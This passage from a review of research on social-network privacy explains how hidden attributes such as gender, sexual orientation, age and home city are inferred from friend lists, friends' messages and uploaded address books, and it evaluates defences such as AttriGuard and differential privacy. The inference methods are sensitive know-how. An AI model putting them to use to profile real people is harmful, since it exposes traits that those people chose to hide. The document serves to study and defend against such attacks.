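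The formula does not use the gender of friend $i$, so a friend who has hidden their own gender can still reveal someone else's, as long as enough of that friend's other friends have disclosed theirs. The usual version of LINK instead uses logistic regression to learn a weight for each possible friend, but it also scores a person by adding up their friends' weights.

Altenburger and Ugander compared one-step and two-step methods by hiding the gender of randomly chosen students and trying to recover it. The one-step methods were majority voting among friends and a method that follows random paths through the network until they reach students of known gender. The two-step methods were LINK and majority voting among friends of friends, which gives more weight to people who share more friends with the student. The two-step methods did better at Amherst. Across the colleges, voting among friends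 of friends considerably outperformed voting among friends. The strength of homophily at a college largely explained how well voting among friends worked there, and the strength of monophily largely explained how well voting among friends of friends worked.

Real colleges have both homophily and monophily, so they also simulated networks in which they could set each separately. With homophily and no monophily, all four methods worked. With monophily and no homophily, the one-step methods had no predictive power, but the two-step methods still performed well, so a hidden attribute can be exposed even without homophily.

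Altenburger and Ugander could infer gender well from a survey of American high schools, even though it let each student name at most five male and five female friends. This limit suppresses any gender preference in the names a student gives, but not in who names a student. If nearly all the girls name the same boy, for example, naming him is a strong sign that a student is a girl. Altenburger and Ugander concluded that limits of this kind cannot guarantee privacy.

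Like the early attacks, these tests covered only people who had disclosed the trait being predicted. The finding still changes what a person would need to protect. In the Stanford News article, Ugander said that "the realm of network privacy is even smaller than we previously thought".

### Graph neural networks

Most recent methods for this task are graph neural networks. These represent each person as a list of numbers, starting with their profile data. In each round, the network combines a person's list with those of their friends, using weights learned from people whose attribute is known. After two rounds, the list also contains information from friends of friends. Combining tends to make friends' lists more alike, which improves predictions when friends share the attribute but can worsen them when they don't.

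In *Large Scale Learning on Non-Homophilous Graphs*, Lim, Hohne and colleagues (2021) compared 14 methods on networks where connected people or items often differ. Two of their tasks were to infer self-reported gender, for 41,554 people in one of the 2005 college networks and for 1.6 million users of Pokec. Only 44.5% of the ties on Pokec join people of the same gender. Random mixing between two groups would give at least 50%, so Pokec users have slightly more friends of the other gender than expected by chance.

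Lim and colleagues also built LINKX, a method that processes a person's friend list and profile data in two separate small neural networks and combines the results. The table gives the accuracy of several methods after training on half the users.

| Method | Evidence | College network | Pokec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network without the graph | Profile data | 73.6% | 62.4% |
| Spreading known genders to friends | Ties | 63.2% | 53.1% |
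| Spreading known genders to friends of friends | Ties | 74.1% | 76.8% |
| LINK | Ties | 80.8% | 80.5% |
| Standard graph neural network | Ties and profile data | 82.5% | 75.5% |
| LINKX | Ties and profile data | 84.7% | 82.0% |

On Pokec, the one-step method was only about three percentage points better than a coin toss. Going one step further, to friends of friends, added nearly 24 points. The standard graph neural network also did worse than LINK, even though it had profile data too. MixHop, a graph neural network that treats friends and friends of friends separately, reached 81.1%, closing the gap with LINK.

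LINK did much better here than on the first-year students in Zheleva and Getoor's data. One likely reason is that LINK has to estimate each friend's preference from that friend's own friends who disclosed the attribute, and a single year group at a small college provides few of them.

Newer methods have added less than the move from friends to friends of friends did. *Rethinking the Graph Polynomial Filter via Positive and Negative Coupling Analysis* (2024) compared seven methods on the same Pokec task, and the best was 82.8% accurate. Other methods may have done better, but this is only about two percentage points above LINK, a 2009 method that uses no profile data.

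### Combining friends with behaviour and profiles

An attacker who can see a person's friend list can often also see other information, such as the apps they have reviewed. Gong and Liu (2016), in *You are Who You Know and How You Behave*, combined both kinds of evidence for 1.1 million people who used Google+, then Google's social network, and Google Play, its app store. They built a network that linked each person to their friends, the items they had liked or reviewed, and the attribute values they had disclosed, such as a city.

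Their attack first gives the target a fixed number of votes. In each round, everyone who holds votes passes them on to their friends and to people with whom they share an item or an attribute value. Some votes return to the target each time, which keeps most of them near people who resemble the target. Once the votes have spread, each person divides theirs among the attribute values they have disclosed. The attack predicts that the target has the values with the most votes.

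The attack correctly inferred the cities where people had lived for 57% of users, and for more than 90% when it made predictions only for the half of users with the most confident results. Its precision, the share of its predictions that were right, was more than 20% higher than that of attacks using only friends and about 100% higher than that of attacks using only behaviour, so the friend-based attacks must have been much more precise than the behaviour-based ones. Simply giving a classifier both sets of data made the results worse.

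Gong and Liu tested city, employer and major, so their results don't show how much behaviour would add for age, gender or ethnicity, but they suggest how it could help. Using a period-tracking app is strong evidence that someone is a woman, and someone who likes the same apps, books and music as users from China may be from China too. Such evidence would matter most for people with few friends.

All the methods so far need at least some people in the target's own network to disclose the attribute. LINK especially depends on them, because each of its weights belongs to a particular friend and can't be used in another network. *Taipan* (Song and Palanisamy, 2026) removed this requirement. Its attack trains a graph neural network on one network where the attributes are known, then infers several attributes at once in another network where nobody has disclosed them. It uses both the ties and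 the remaining profile data.

The attack was tested on two samples of Pokec users from different provinces. When the training and target networks came from the same sample, with no people in common, the average area under the ROC curve was 0.71 to 0.80, compared with about 0.5 for guesses based on how common each value was. The attack inferred every attribute correctly for 47% to 57% of people, compared with about 20% for those guesses. The area under the curve was 0.11 to 0.26 higher for the easiest attribute than for the hardest.

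Training on one province and attacking the other reduced the average to between 0.64 and 0.66. A simpler approach that used a separate model for each attribute scored higher on this measure, at 0.67 to 0.73. An outsider with data from elsewhere can therefore learn something about a network in which everyone hides the attribute, but noticeably less than an outsider with data from the same population.

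Hiding attributes in the training data did not help much either. With only 10% of the labels, the attack remained competitive with separate models that had all of them, much as He and colleagues found with their invented attribute in 2006. People with many friends and people whose friends shared their attributes were the most exposed.

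## Inferring facts about people who disclosed nothing, 2012 to 2019

The earlier attacks inferred the attributes of people who had an account and a list of friends, even if they had left their age or gender blank. In 2012 researchers began to ask what a service could work out about people who had never signed up.

A service can learn about people who have disclosed nothing from its members' address books. When Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues studied this in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)* (2012), Facebook was still asking new members for their email password so that it could search their contacts, which included people who were not on Facebook. If the same email address appeared in ten members' contacts, Facebook knew ten acquaintances of its owner. The likely attacker is therefore the service rather than a stranger, who could copy public friend lists but wouldn't have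 members' address books.

### Which non-members know each other

Horvát and colleagues asked whether a service could tell which non-members knew each other. A tie between two people is not an attribute like age, but most of the attacks described so far need a friend graph, and predicted ties would extend that graph to people outside the service.

Horvát and colleagues had no real data on ties between non-members, so they used the Facebook networks of students at five American universities as a stand-in, treating each network as a complete society. They labelled some students as members and the rest as non-members, and let a set share of the members upload their contacts. Nobody knew exactly how people decide to join a service, so the researchers tried five models of joining. In some, the service spread only from friend to friend, and in one, people joined at random.

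Horvát and colleagues gave their program the ties between members and the ties from uploading members to non-members. It tried to infer the ties between non-members who shared at least one member contact. For each pair, it counted their shared contacts and the ties among the people around them. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, turned these counts into a probability that the pair were tied. They trained it on four universities and tested it on the fifth.

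They report an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.85, even with conservative assumptions about how many people join and share their contacts. This means a pair of acquaintances scored higher than a pair of strangers at least 85% of the time. Predictions generally improved as more people joined and more members uploaded their contacts, and how people joined usually made little difference.

Many individual predictions could still be wrong, because pairs of strangers greatly outnumbered pairs of acquaintances. Horvát and colleagues acknowledge that the result also depends on non-members' friendships being structured like members' and on Facebook ties being a fair substitute for email contacts. But their program used only the pattern of ties, while a real service would also have its members' ages, sexes and approximate locations.

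### Replaying the growth of Friendster

Data from Friendster, an early social network that had since shut down, let researchers avoid simulating who joins. The Internet Archive had kept the public data of Friendster's first 20 million users, and the site had numbered its users in the order they joined. Researchers could therefore pick a moment, treat everyone who had joined by then as members and everyone who joined later as outsiders, and predict the outsiders' attributes from the members' data. They could then check the predictions against the profiles that the outsiders filled in after joining.

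*Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Sarigöl, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2014) used this method to predict sexual orientation. It sorted users into six classes that combined gender with orientation, such as bisexual women. To make predictions about outsiders, the classifier used only information about their friends, so it had to infer gender as well as orientation.

They measured the results with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when predictions match the truth no more often than chance and 1 when they always match. Kappa rose as the network grew, with a slope between 0.12 and 0.16 depending on how many members shared their contacts, so growth from 10% to 90% of the eventual users would add roughly 0.1. Much of the gain was in coverage. As more members shared contacts, more outsiders had at least one known friend, so the classifier could make predictions about more of them. The share of its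 predictions that were right changed much less.

With 60% of users inside the network and 90% of those sharing their contacts, the classifier chose the right class for 52% of outsiders with at least one friend inside. Straight men made up about 47% of the users in the study, so always guessing "straight man" would have been nearly as accurate if the outsiders had a similar mix. Predictions were more accurate for people with more friends inside, and for people whose friends were well connected.

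The risk also differed between groups. In a separate test on members who had hidden their orientation, gay men lost the most privacy as other members disclosed theirs. Kappa, which measures accuracy beyond chance, rose with a slope of 0.24 for gay men and 0.02 for straight men. Among outsiders, the network's growth exposed bisexual women the most, with a slope of 0.30 to 0.35, compared with about 0.1 for gay men. Gay women were hard to identify in both tests. Among members, up to 60% of the classifier's guesses of "gay woman" were right, but it identified only 2% to 4% of the gay women.

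Working alone, Garcia returned to the Friendster data in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks* (2017). He predicted users' sexual orientation and relationship status from their friends without training a classifier. Friendships followed regular patterns for both attributes. For example, straight women on Friendster were more likely to be friends with men, according to Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*.

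Garcia replayed the network's growth at different levels of contact sharing. Predictions about outsiders improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contacts, and each change increased the effect of the other.

Simple counting suggests why the two effects multiply. A friend gives the service evidence about an outsider only if that friend has joined and has also shared their contacts. If an outsider has $k$ friends, a share $t$ of them have joined, and a share $\rho$ of those have uploaded their contacts, the expected number of informative friends is

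$$k \cdot t \cdot \rho.$$

If 20% of a person's 50 friends have joined a service and half of those share their contacts, the service has evidence from five friends. Doubling either share raises that to ten, and doubling both raises it to twenty. Accuracy may not rise in proportion, because each extra friend usually adds less information than the one before.

Friendster's data did not record who had shared their contacts, so Sarigöl and colleagues picked members at random to treat as sharers. Real sharers might differ from other members, for instance by having more friends.

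### Locating people before they joined Twitter

Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, used the app that produced each tweet to infer who had shared their contacts with Twitter. They counted anyone who had tweeted at least once from Twitter's iPhone or Android app as having shared them. This group made up more than 78% of the users in their data.

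They generated random user numbers and kept the accounts that met conditions such as using Twitter in English and having at least 50 friends and 50 followers. This left 1,017 people. For each, they collected everyone that person had mentioned in at least four tweets, 68,447 contacts in all, as a stand-in for the phone contacts that Twitter would have seen.

Garcia and colleagues then tried to predict where each of the 1,017 people lived by picking the most common city among only those contacts who had joined Twitter earlier and shared their address books. They checked the predictions against the city each person tweeted from most often, according to the coordinates attached to their tweets, or else against the location in their profile. They could establish a location for only 630 of the people.

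The median error in locating people who had not yet joined Twitter was 68.7 km, compared with 6,308.9 km when the predictions used the same number of randomly chosen users. The method named the right city in 32% of cases, while predictions from random users almost never did. Methods that use a person's own Twitter data typically have errors of 28 to 57 km, so people who had not yet joined were only somewhat harder to locate than people who were already tweeting.

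The random-user baseline is easy to beat, because random users could live anywhere in the world. Guessing the right country would remove most of a 6,000 km error, and in this data most of a person's earlier-joining contacts lived in that person's country. But getting the exact city right 32% of the time is impressive on its own, since there were so many cities to choose from.

People with more contacts who had joined and shared their address books tended to be easier to locate. In a fitted model, doubling the number of such contacts was associated with an error about 29% lower. But the rank correlation between the number of these contacts and the error was only −0.155, so many people with few contacts were easy to locate and many with more were not. Garcia and colleagues also varied the share of contacts who disclosed their address books at random, from 10% to 90%. The error fell as the share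 rose, but even at 10% it was far below the error for random users.

They also tried to predict what people would write in their profile biographies. A program turned each biography into a pair of numbers, so that similar biographies would point in similar directions, and they predicted a person's pair by averaging those of the person's contacts. Across all users, this was no better than using random users, but it was clearly better for people with more contacts than average. A few friends may therefore be enough to infer where someone is, but not what their biography says.

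### What friends' messages reveal

What friends write can also expose a person. Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2017), in *Writer Profiling Without the Writer's Text*, tested how much the messages sent to a person reveal about them. The people studied were Twitter users themselves, but the method used nothing they had written.

Jurgens and colleagues found English-speaking users who had stated an attribute, for example by describing themselves as "father to two girls", and who had received at least 100 tweets from others. They trained classifiers on three kinds of text: the person's own tweets, their contacts' tweets to anyone, and tweets others had sent to the person. The table compares the classifiers' accuracy on each kind of text with the baseline.

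| Attribute | Baseline | Own tweets | Contacts' tweets | Tweets sent to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 52.0% | 75.2% | 71.7% | 79.8% |
| Religion | 63.2% | 71.5% | 78.9% | 74.4% |
| Diet | 51.3% | 55.7% | 54.2% | 62.6% |
| Extroversion | 64.8% | 65.3% | 64.2% | 67.3% |

Messages sent to a person predicted all four attributes better than the person's own tweets did, though only barely for extroversion. They were better at predicting gender partly because people address one another in gendered ways, such as "bro" or "ladies". Other clues were less direct. Tweets to men more often mentioned teams, coaches and players, and tweets to women more often contained "love", "beautiful" and "mom".

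Age was the exception. The typical error, calculated from the mean squared errors, was about 4.1 years using a person's own tweets and 5.4 years using the tweets they received, compared with 6.2 years for always guessing the average age. The correlation between predicted and actual ages was only about 0.25 for every kind of text. The users' average age was 21, so these figures are weak evidence about older adults.

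Most of the accuracy came from the first few senders, and adding more after about 20 helped little. Closer contacts revealed more about gender and age, but not about religion, diet or extroversion. Jurgens and colleagues suggest that people adjust how they talk to someone according to what they can see, such as a name or a profile picture, while a person's religion or diet may not be obvious even to friends.

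A user has little control over what others write, so Jurgens and colleagues simulated adding new contacts whose messages would mislead the classifier. For gender, religion and extroversion, adding 25% more contacts brought accuracy close to chance, but only if the user knew exactly what the classifier measured. A simpler rule, in which women added people who usually talked to men and men added people who usually talked to women, required 80% more contacts to have the same effect on gender. The simulation also assumed that the new contacts would address a woman exactly as they had addressed a man, which is unlikely.

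### How much of a person is in their friends' posts

In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (2017, final version 2019), Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell looked for a limit that would apply to any prediction method, whereas Jurgens and colleagues tested particular classifiers on particular attributes. They took about 31 million posts from 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each user mentioned most, and measured how well one person's past posts could predict the next word another would write.

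They did this by looking for repeated sequences of words. Let $A$ be a person's text and $B$ a contact's text, with $N_A$ and $N_B$ words. For each position $i$ in $A$, let $\Lambda_i$ be the length of the shortest run of words starting there that had not already appeared in $B$. The estimated uncertainty about the person's next word, in bits, is then

$$\hat{h}(A \mid B) = \frac{N_A \log_2 N_B}{\sum_i \Lambda_i}.$$

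The uncertainty is lower when the runs that the contact had already written are longer. To measure how predictable people are from their own past, Bagrow and colleagues used the person's own earlier posts as $B$. The uncertainty averaged about 6.6 bits, the same as choosing at random among about 97 words. The formula gives this value for a text of 10,000 words in which the shortest new run averages two words. They then converted the uncertainty into predictability, the highest share of next words that any method could guess correctly, which averaged about 53%.

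The posts of eight or nine contacts were together as informative as the person's own past posts. Extrapolating beyond the 15 contacts in their data, Bagrow and colleagues estimated that contacts alone would allow a predictability of up to 60.8%, compared with 64.0% for contacts and the person's own posts combined. Their best-known result, that a person's social ties contain 95% of the achievable predictive accuracy, is the ratio of these two figures.

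That 95% is a share of next-word predictability, and much of what makes the next word predictable is common to everyone who writes in English about the same news. To check this, Bagrow and colleagues replaced the real contacts with random users, and separately with random tweets posted at about the same times. Both replacements reached a limit of 51.2%, which is 80% of the achievable accuracy of 64.0%. It is fairer to measure real contacts against the strangers' limit. They close about three quarters of the gap between 51.2% and 64.0%, and the person's own posts are needed for the rest.

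Three quarters is still a lot, but it doesn't mean that an attacker could infer three quarters of someone's attributes, because Bagrow and colleagues did not predict any attributes. They argue that a model able to predict a person's words could also estimate how likely that person is to make certain statements about a political party, and so build a profile. Researchers later tried this with far more capable language models.

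Contacts who often wrote to the person revealed more than those who rarely did, but how often the person wrote to them made almost no difference. Contacts with many ties of their own revealed less, and so did contacts who posted a lot, perhaps because their posts covered too many unrelated topics. Bagrow and colleagues warn that the evidence would go out of date after someone left a platform, because their friends would keep changing and would no longer be talking to them there.

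### Privacy that depends on other people

Research on outsiders led to much the same conclusion. Sarigöl and colleagues wrote that staying off a social network does not guarantee more privacy to someone with enough friends on it, and that privacy should be considered "a collective concept". Garcia and colleagues compared the problem to pollution from oil, which can harm people who never benefit from the oil. A privacy policy is an agreement between one user and one company, but a user who accepts it and uploads an address book also gives away information about everyone listed there.

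Garcia and colleagues say they found evidence that a service could build shadow profiles, but none that such profiles exist. Facebook had the data to build them, since more than a billion users of its mobile apps had given it permission to read their phone contacts. Garcia's lecture slides, *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks*, also list a 2013 bug that exposed private information about six million Facebook users, some of whom found mobile numbers in what he calls their shadow profiles. This is evidence that Facebook stored contact details, but not that it inferred anyone's sexual orientation or home city from them.

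In *Facebook Shadow Profiles*, Aguiar, Peukert and colleagues use the term "shadow profile" more broadly, for what Facebook can learn by tracking people across other websites, whether or not they have an account. Such tracking can expose people even if none of their friends share anything.

Every outsider in the Friendster and Twitter studies eventually joined, because checking the predictions required a profile. People who never join may have fewer friends on the service, or friends less willing to upload their contacts, which would make the predictions worse. Garcia and colleagues say that the risk to such people can be fully understood only by testing predictions on volunteers who have never used the service. None of these studies predicted an outsider's age or ethnicity, and the only one to predict gender combined it with sexual orientation in a single class.

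## Defences for friend lists, 2009 to 2018

People who stay off a service have no settings there to change, so they can't stop it from building a shadow profile of them. Members can control some of what outsiders see, and from 2009 researchers tested how well this protected them, often in the same papers that described the attacks.

### Hiding the profile and the friend list

The simplest defence is to hide the attribute itself. Dey, Tang and colleagues could measure how well this worked in *Estimating Age Privacy Leakage in Online Social Networks* (2012) because Facebook changed its rules between their two visits. In July 2009, they joined Facebook's New York City network and copied the full profiles of 1.67 million members. Facebook then closed its regional networks. By March 2010, strangers saw only a limited profile, and just 1.5% of the New Yorkers still showed their age on it.

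The researchers estimated ages from the limited profiles and checked them against the birth years that about 419,000 of these users had given in 2009. Most of these users had since stopped showing their birth year to strangers, so the test is more realistic than one that hides the birth years of people who still disclose them. It still leaves out anyone who never gave a birth year.

If a user listed a year of high school graduation, the researchers converted it to a birth year, with an average error of 1.1 years. If not, but at least six of the user's friends were in the same class at the same school, they assumed the user was in it too, with an average error of 1.9 years. For nearly everyone else, they estimated age as the 70th percentile of friends' ages, repeating this several times so that each round could use the previous round's estimates. The average error for this group was 4.5 years.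 Across all users it was 2.7 years, compared with 8.5 for giving everyone the average birth year.

Hiding the friend list as well gave little protection, because an outsider can search other people's public lists for the user's name, a method called reverse lookup. Dey and colleagues counted 235,377 users who hid their age, graduation year and friend list. By searching only the lists of other New Yorkers, they found at least 11 friends for 55% of these users, and estimated their ages with an average error of 2.8 years.

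This error is almost the same as for users in general, but the comparison probably makes the attack look more accurate than it was. Users under 40 hid their friend lists far more often than users over 50, and younger people's ages were easier to estimate. The researchers also made no estimate for the 45% with fewer than 11 known friends. However, a larger search that included lists from outside New York would have found more friends.

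Older users' ages were much harder to infer, whatever their settings. For users up to 50, the average error was less than a tenth of their age, but for those over 70 it was more than a quarter, or at least 17 years. Older users had fewer friends, of more varied ages, and their friends' average age stopped rising steadily once users were past 60.

Dey and colleagues urged Facebook to protect people who hide their friend lists by also removing them from the public version of every friend's list. This would not burden users, but no user could do it alone.

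### Staying out of revealing groups

Membership in public groups could also reveal hidden attributes, so Zheleva and Getoor tested the effect of having people with private profiles avoid the most revealing groups. These have low entropy, meaning that most members share the same value of the attribute. In their Flickr data, with half the profiles public, the attack based on group membership no longer succeeded at inferring users' countries once private users stayed out of such groups.

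This is the clearest success among the early defences, and users can leave a group without anyone's permission. But it protects only against inference from groups. LINK, which uses friend links instead, had doubled the baseline on the same users. Users would also have to leave groups for people from their own country, which may be the ones they most want to be in.

Users also have difficulty knowing which groups to leave, because a name like "::PONX::" doesn't indicate what membership reveals, and a diverse group can become uniform as people join and leave. Zheleva and Getoor therefore wanted sites to warn users about revealing groups and let them show their memberships only to friends. They also suggested that publishers of supposedly anonymous datasets consider removing such groups first.

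### Settings that everyone concerned agrees on

A more direct defence against reverse lookup is to give both people in a friendship control over who sees it. In *unFriendly* (2010), Thomas, Grier and Nicol first measured how often friends' privacy settings conflicted. In about 83,000 Facebook profiles from two regional networks, they found that friends' public pages exposed more than 1.6 million friendships and about 700,000 wall posts involving people with private profiles.

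They then hid the attributes on public profiles and tried to predict them from this kind of exposed information. For people with more than 50 exposed items, friends' profiles predicted religious views with 83.5% accuracy, against a baseline of 75.5%. Posts people had written on their friends' walls predicted gender with 76.3% accuracy, against 61.9%. The gains for other attributes were mostly smaller, but accuracy rose steadily with the number of exposed items.

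Their proposal was to show an item only to viewers whom everyone involved accepts. If $P_u$ is the set of people whom the page's owner allows to see it, and $V_w$ is the set whom each person $w$ mentioned in the item allows, then the audience is

$$P_u \cap \bigcap_w V_w.$$

Thomas and colleagues built two Facebook applications, one imitating the friend list and one the wall, that automatically applied the privacy settings of the people mentioned as well as the page owner's. If Alice showed her friend list to everyone and Bob showed his only to friends, a stranger who opened Alice's list would not see Bob on it. The applications also hid any reference to a person who had set no policy.

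The rule can be very restrictive when an item names many people. If a photograph shows five people with no friends in common, and each allows only friends to see it, nobody can see it. Thomas and colleagues accepted this in order to satisfy everyone, and pointed out that most of the conflicts they found involved only two people.

They did not test how far the rule would reduce an attacker's accuracy. Their applications were only demonstrations, because Facebook did not let outside developers alter its real friend lists and walls. The rule would not restrict Facebook itself. Other researchers had built tools that encrypted profile details to hide them from the site, but the site still controlled the friend graph, and the tools did not cover what friends posted.

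### Removing and adding ties

A person can end a revealing friendship instead of hiding it. Lindamood and colleagues tested this on the roughly 35,000 Dallas-area users whose politics they had tried to predict. They deleted the ten most telling friend links from each person, the ten most telling profile details from everyone who listed them, or both. The table shows how accurate their classifiers were afterwards.

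| Classifier | Nothing removed | Ten links removed | Ten details removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend links | 71.6% | 58.6% | 69.8% | 60.7% |
| Profile details | 79.4% | 79.4% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Average of the two | 79.7% | 78.0% | 71.8% | 70.7% |

Deleting links made the classifier that relied on them much less accurate, but an attacker who also had the profile details lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. Deleting both links and details still left the combined classifier right about 71% of the time. Lindamood and colleagues thought that removing both was the best defence but "probably infeasible" if people were to keep using the network.

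The order of deletion mattered too. Removing the single most telling detail lowered the profile classifier's accuracy to about that of guessing the larger group for everyone, but removing the next one raised it again. The first detail was a sign that a user was liberal and the second that a user was conservative, so deleting only the first made the classifier more likely to call people conservative. A user who deleted one more revealing detail could therefore become easier to classify, with no way of knowing it.

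In *Measuring Privacy Risk in Online Social Networks* (2009), Becker and Chen built a Facebook application called PrivAware to find out how many friends a person would have to give up to keep hidden attributes from being inferred. It inferred twelve attributes, including age, by taking the most common value among a user's friends, provided enough of them shared it. For the 93 people who took part, it was right 59.5% of the time when they had listed the answer, and 72.3% of the time for age.

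PrivAware then removed friends until it could no longer infer anything. The best method, removing the friends who had the most friends in common with the user, took an average of 54 removals for people with fewer than 200 friends. Across all participants, who had 134 friends on average, it took 111. These averages need some caution, because removing friends at random reportedly took 145, more than the average participant had. Becker and Chen attributed this to a few people with very many friends. Even the smaller figures would mean removing a large share of one's friends.

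Becker and Chen preferred hiding risky friends to removing them, but reverse lookup can find hidden friends. They also considered, but did not test, adding fake friends so that the most common value among a user's friends would be wrong. The fake friends could confuse the user's real friends and would have to accept the user's friend requests.

Homophily means that both approaches require large changes to a friend list. If 70% of ties stay inside a group, someone with seven friends from group A and three from group B almost certainly belongs to A. To bring the probability back to 50%, that person would have to drop four of the seven or add four from B. LINK is even harder to mislead, because a friend's weight depends on who that friend's other friends are, and the user may not be able to see them.

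### Adding misleading signals

Ratings and "likes" are easier to change than friendships, because nobody else has to agree. Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis (2012) showed in *BlurMe* that a recommender system could infer a user's gender from film ratings, and designed ways to hide it by adding ratings. For a woman, BlurMe picks the films she has not rated that a classifier associates most strongly with men, and gives each its average rating. Strucks, Slokom and Larson (2019) report that in the original tests, a standard classifier identified gender correctly 80.2% of the time before BlurMe added ratings. BlurMe could block such classifiers, but Strucks and colleagues found that simple plots of the data could reveal its use.

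BlurMe has to know a user's gender to hide it. Someone who won't tell a website their gender must therefore tell BlurMe, and a breach of BlurMe would expose the gender of all its users at once.

Misleading signals also work less well when many people send them. *On the Effectiveness of Obfuscation Techniques in Online Social Networks* (Chen, Boreli and colleagues, 2014) tested this on 1.9 million Facebook profiles by altering the films, music and other interests people listed. One user who followed the paper's strategy could hold an attacker's accuracy down to 45%. When 10% of users followed it, accuracy rose to 75%, and when 20% did so by adding or replacing items, it rose to 85%. If many women list the same "male" films, a classifier trained on the altered profiles learns that those films suggest a woman.

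Chen and colleagues tried updating the strategy as profiles changed. Updating helped, but the gain was significant only while a small share of users took part. In a separate survey, people were more willing to add popular and well-regarded items, which further limits the choice of false signals.

Very low accuracy can also be misleading. When everyone altered half their items to hide gender, the attacker's accuracy fell from 87% to 30%. But gender had only two values in this data, so an attacker who knew about the defence could reverse every guess and be right 70% of the time. The safest result is an accuracy close to the baseline, which the next defence aimed for.

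### AttriGuard

*AttriGuard* (Jia and Gong, 2018) protects users by making small, carefully chosen changes to a classifier's input, which can cause it to give a wrong answer. Researchers usually study such changes as attacks. AttriGuard makes them on the user's behalf, through software such as a browser extension, and doesn't need to know the true value of the hidden attribute.

The first step is to find, for each possible value of the attribute, the smallest change that makes a classifier predict that value. Jia and Gong applied this to Google Play app ratings, trying to hide the city where a user lived. For each of 25 cities, the program finds the rating whose change would move the classifier furthest towards that city, changes it, and repeats until the classifier predicts that city. The city the classifier already predicts needs no change. A user can allow the program to alter existing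 ratings, add new ones, or both.

The second step is to choose one of these 25 changes at random. If $\mathbf{r}_i$ is the change that leads to city $i$, $\lVert \mathbf{r}_i\rVert_0$ is the number of ratings it alters, and $M_i$ is the probability of choosing it, AttriGuard solves

$$\min_{M}\ \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{M_i} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i M_i \lVert \mathbf{r}_i\rVert_0 \le \beta,$$

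where the probabilities $M_i$ add up to 1. The target $p_i$ can be the share of people who live in city $i$, in which case the attacker learns nothing beyond what the baseline already gives. The limit $\beta$ is the number of ratings that the program may alter on average.

Suppose there are only two cities, a classifier predicts Boston from a user's ratings, and it takes eight changes to the ratings to make it predict Dallas. If the target is an even split between the cities and the limit is an average of four changes, AttriGuard makes the eight changes half the time, which uses up the limit exactly. If the limit is an average of two, it can make them only a quarter of the time, and the classifier still predicts Boston the other three quarters.

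Jia and Gong tested AttriGuard on 16,238 people who had rated an average of 23 apps each. The baseline, guessing the most common city, was right 10% of the time, and ordinary classifiers were right 39% to 44% of the time. When AttriGuard altered no more than four ratings per person on average, it cut the accuracy of several attacks by about 75%, to around the baseline. BlurMe and three other existing defences needed considerably more changes for the same protection. Changing four ratings out of 23 still noticeably alters what a person has said in public. The ratings are also used for the person's recommendations, which AttriGuard harmed less than the other defences did.

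AttriGuard depends on what Jia and Gong call transferability, the assumption that changes that fool one classifier will also fool another. The defender doesn't know which classifier the attacker uses, so AttriGuard trains its own on people who disclose their city. The tests support the assumption within limits. With at most four changes allowed, a neural network trained on the same people as AttriGuard's much simpler classifier inferred the city correctly about 10% of the time. When the two had no training data in common, the network was right less than 15% of the time.

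Jia and Gong also tested attackers who knew about the defence. Training a neural network on altered profiles gave it almost no advantage, unlike in the case where many Facebook users sent the same misleading signals. An attack designed to filter out the false ratings held up better than most, but its accuracy still fell towards the baseline as the limit rose. Jia and Gong acknowledge that a better filter might succeed, that more robust classifiers might require larger changes, and that an attacker who watched someone's ratings over time could learn more than their tests covered.

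An even larger gap, for someone worried about friend lists, is that Jia and Gong left friend graphs to future work and did not test AttriGuard against attacks that combine friends with ratings. Gong and Liu (2018), in *Attribute Inference Attacks in Online Social Networks*, had measured such an attack on the larger dataset from which AttriGuard's test data came. Their reported gains imply that, averaged over city, employer and major, the combined attack was right roughly 42% of the time, the best attack on friends alone about 35%, and the best on behaviour alone about 22%. An attacker who could see friend lists would therefore keep most of the combined attack's accuracy even if the ratings were perfectly defended.

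AttriGuard does not transfer directly from ratings to friend lists. Changing an entry in a friend list means ending a real friendship or persuading somebody to accept a false one, and it also changes the other person's list.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy has a mathematical guarantee, which none of the defences above can offer. It adds random noise to the statistics that the holder of a database releases, so that the results would be almost as likely without any one person's record. As Beigi and Liu explain, a release mechanism $K$ meets the standard if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible results,

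$$\Pr[K(D_1)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[K(D_2)\in S],$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy.

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect a published result, but a friend-based attack doesn't need that person's record. Suppose a school surveys its students and publishes, with differential privacy, that 70% of friendships stay inside a group. Whether Sam answered the survey makes almost no difference to that figure. But if seven of Sam's ten friends openly belong to group A, anyone can combine their profiles with the published figure and conclude that Sam very probably belongs to A, even if Sam never answered the survey.

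Beigi and Liu add that differential privacy assumes independent records, and that dependence weakens the protection. Friends' records are a clear example of dependent records. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. But if Sam's attribute also influenced what ten friends reported, the relevant limit would be $e^{1.1}$, or about 3, because it would have to cover all eleven records.

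Differential privacy also has a local version, in which each person's data receives noise before anyone else sees it. Jia and Gong found that it had to add much more noise than AttriGuard to reduce an attacker's accuracy by the same amount, because it is designed to make any two people's records hard to tell apart, not just to hide one attribute.

### Who has to act

Defences that individuals could apply themselves worked best on information they controlled, such as their own ratings and group memberships. They worked poorly for friend lists because each friendship is also recorded on the friend's list, so even the privacy of a user who hid everything depended on what hundreds of friends chose to show.

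The platform has no such difficulty. When Facebook closed its regional networks, it hid the full profiles of most New York members from strangers in a single step, and it could have blocked reverse lookup centrally too. But a platform may have reasons not to. Zheleva and Getoor noted that predicting the gender and location of people with hidden profiles would make marketing much better targeted. Settings that limit what strangers can see also leave the platform itself with the complete friend graph.

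## From writing-style classifiers to language models, 2006 to 2024

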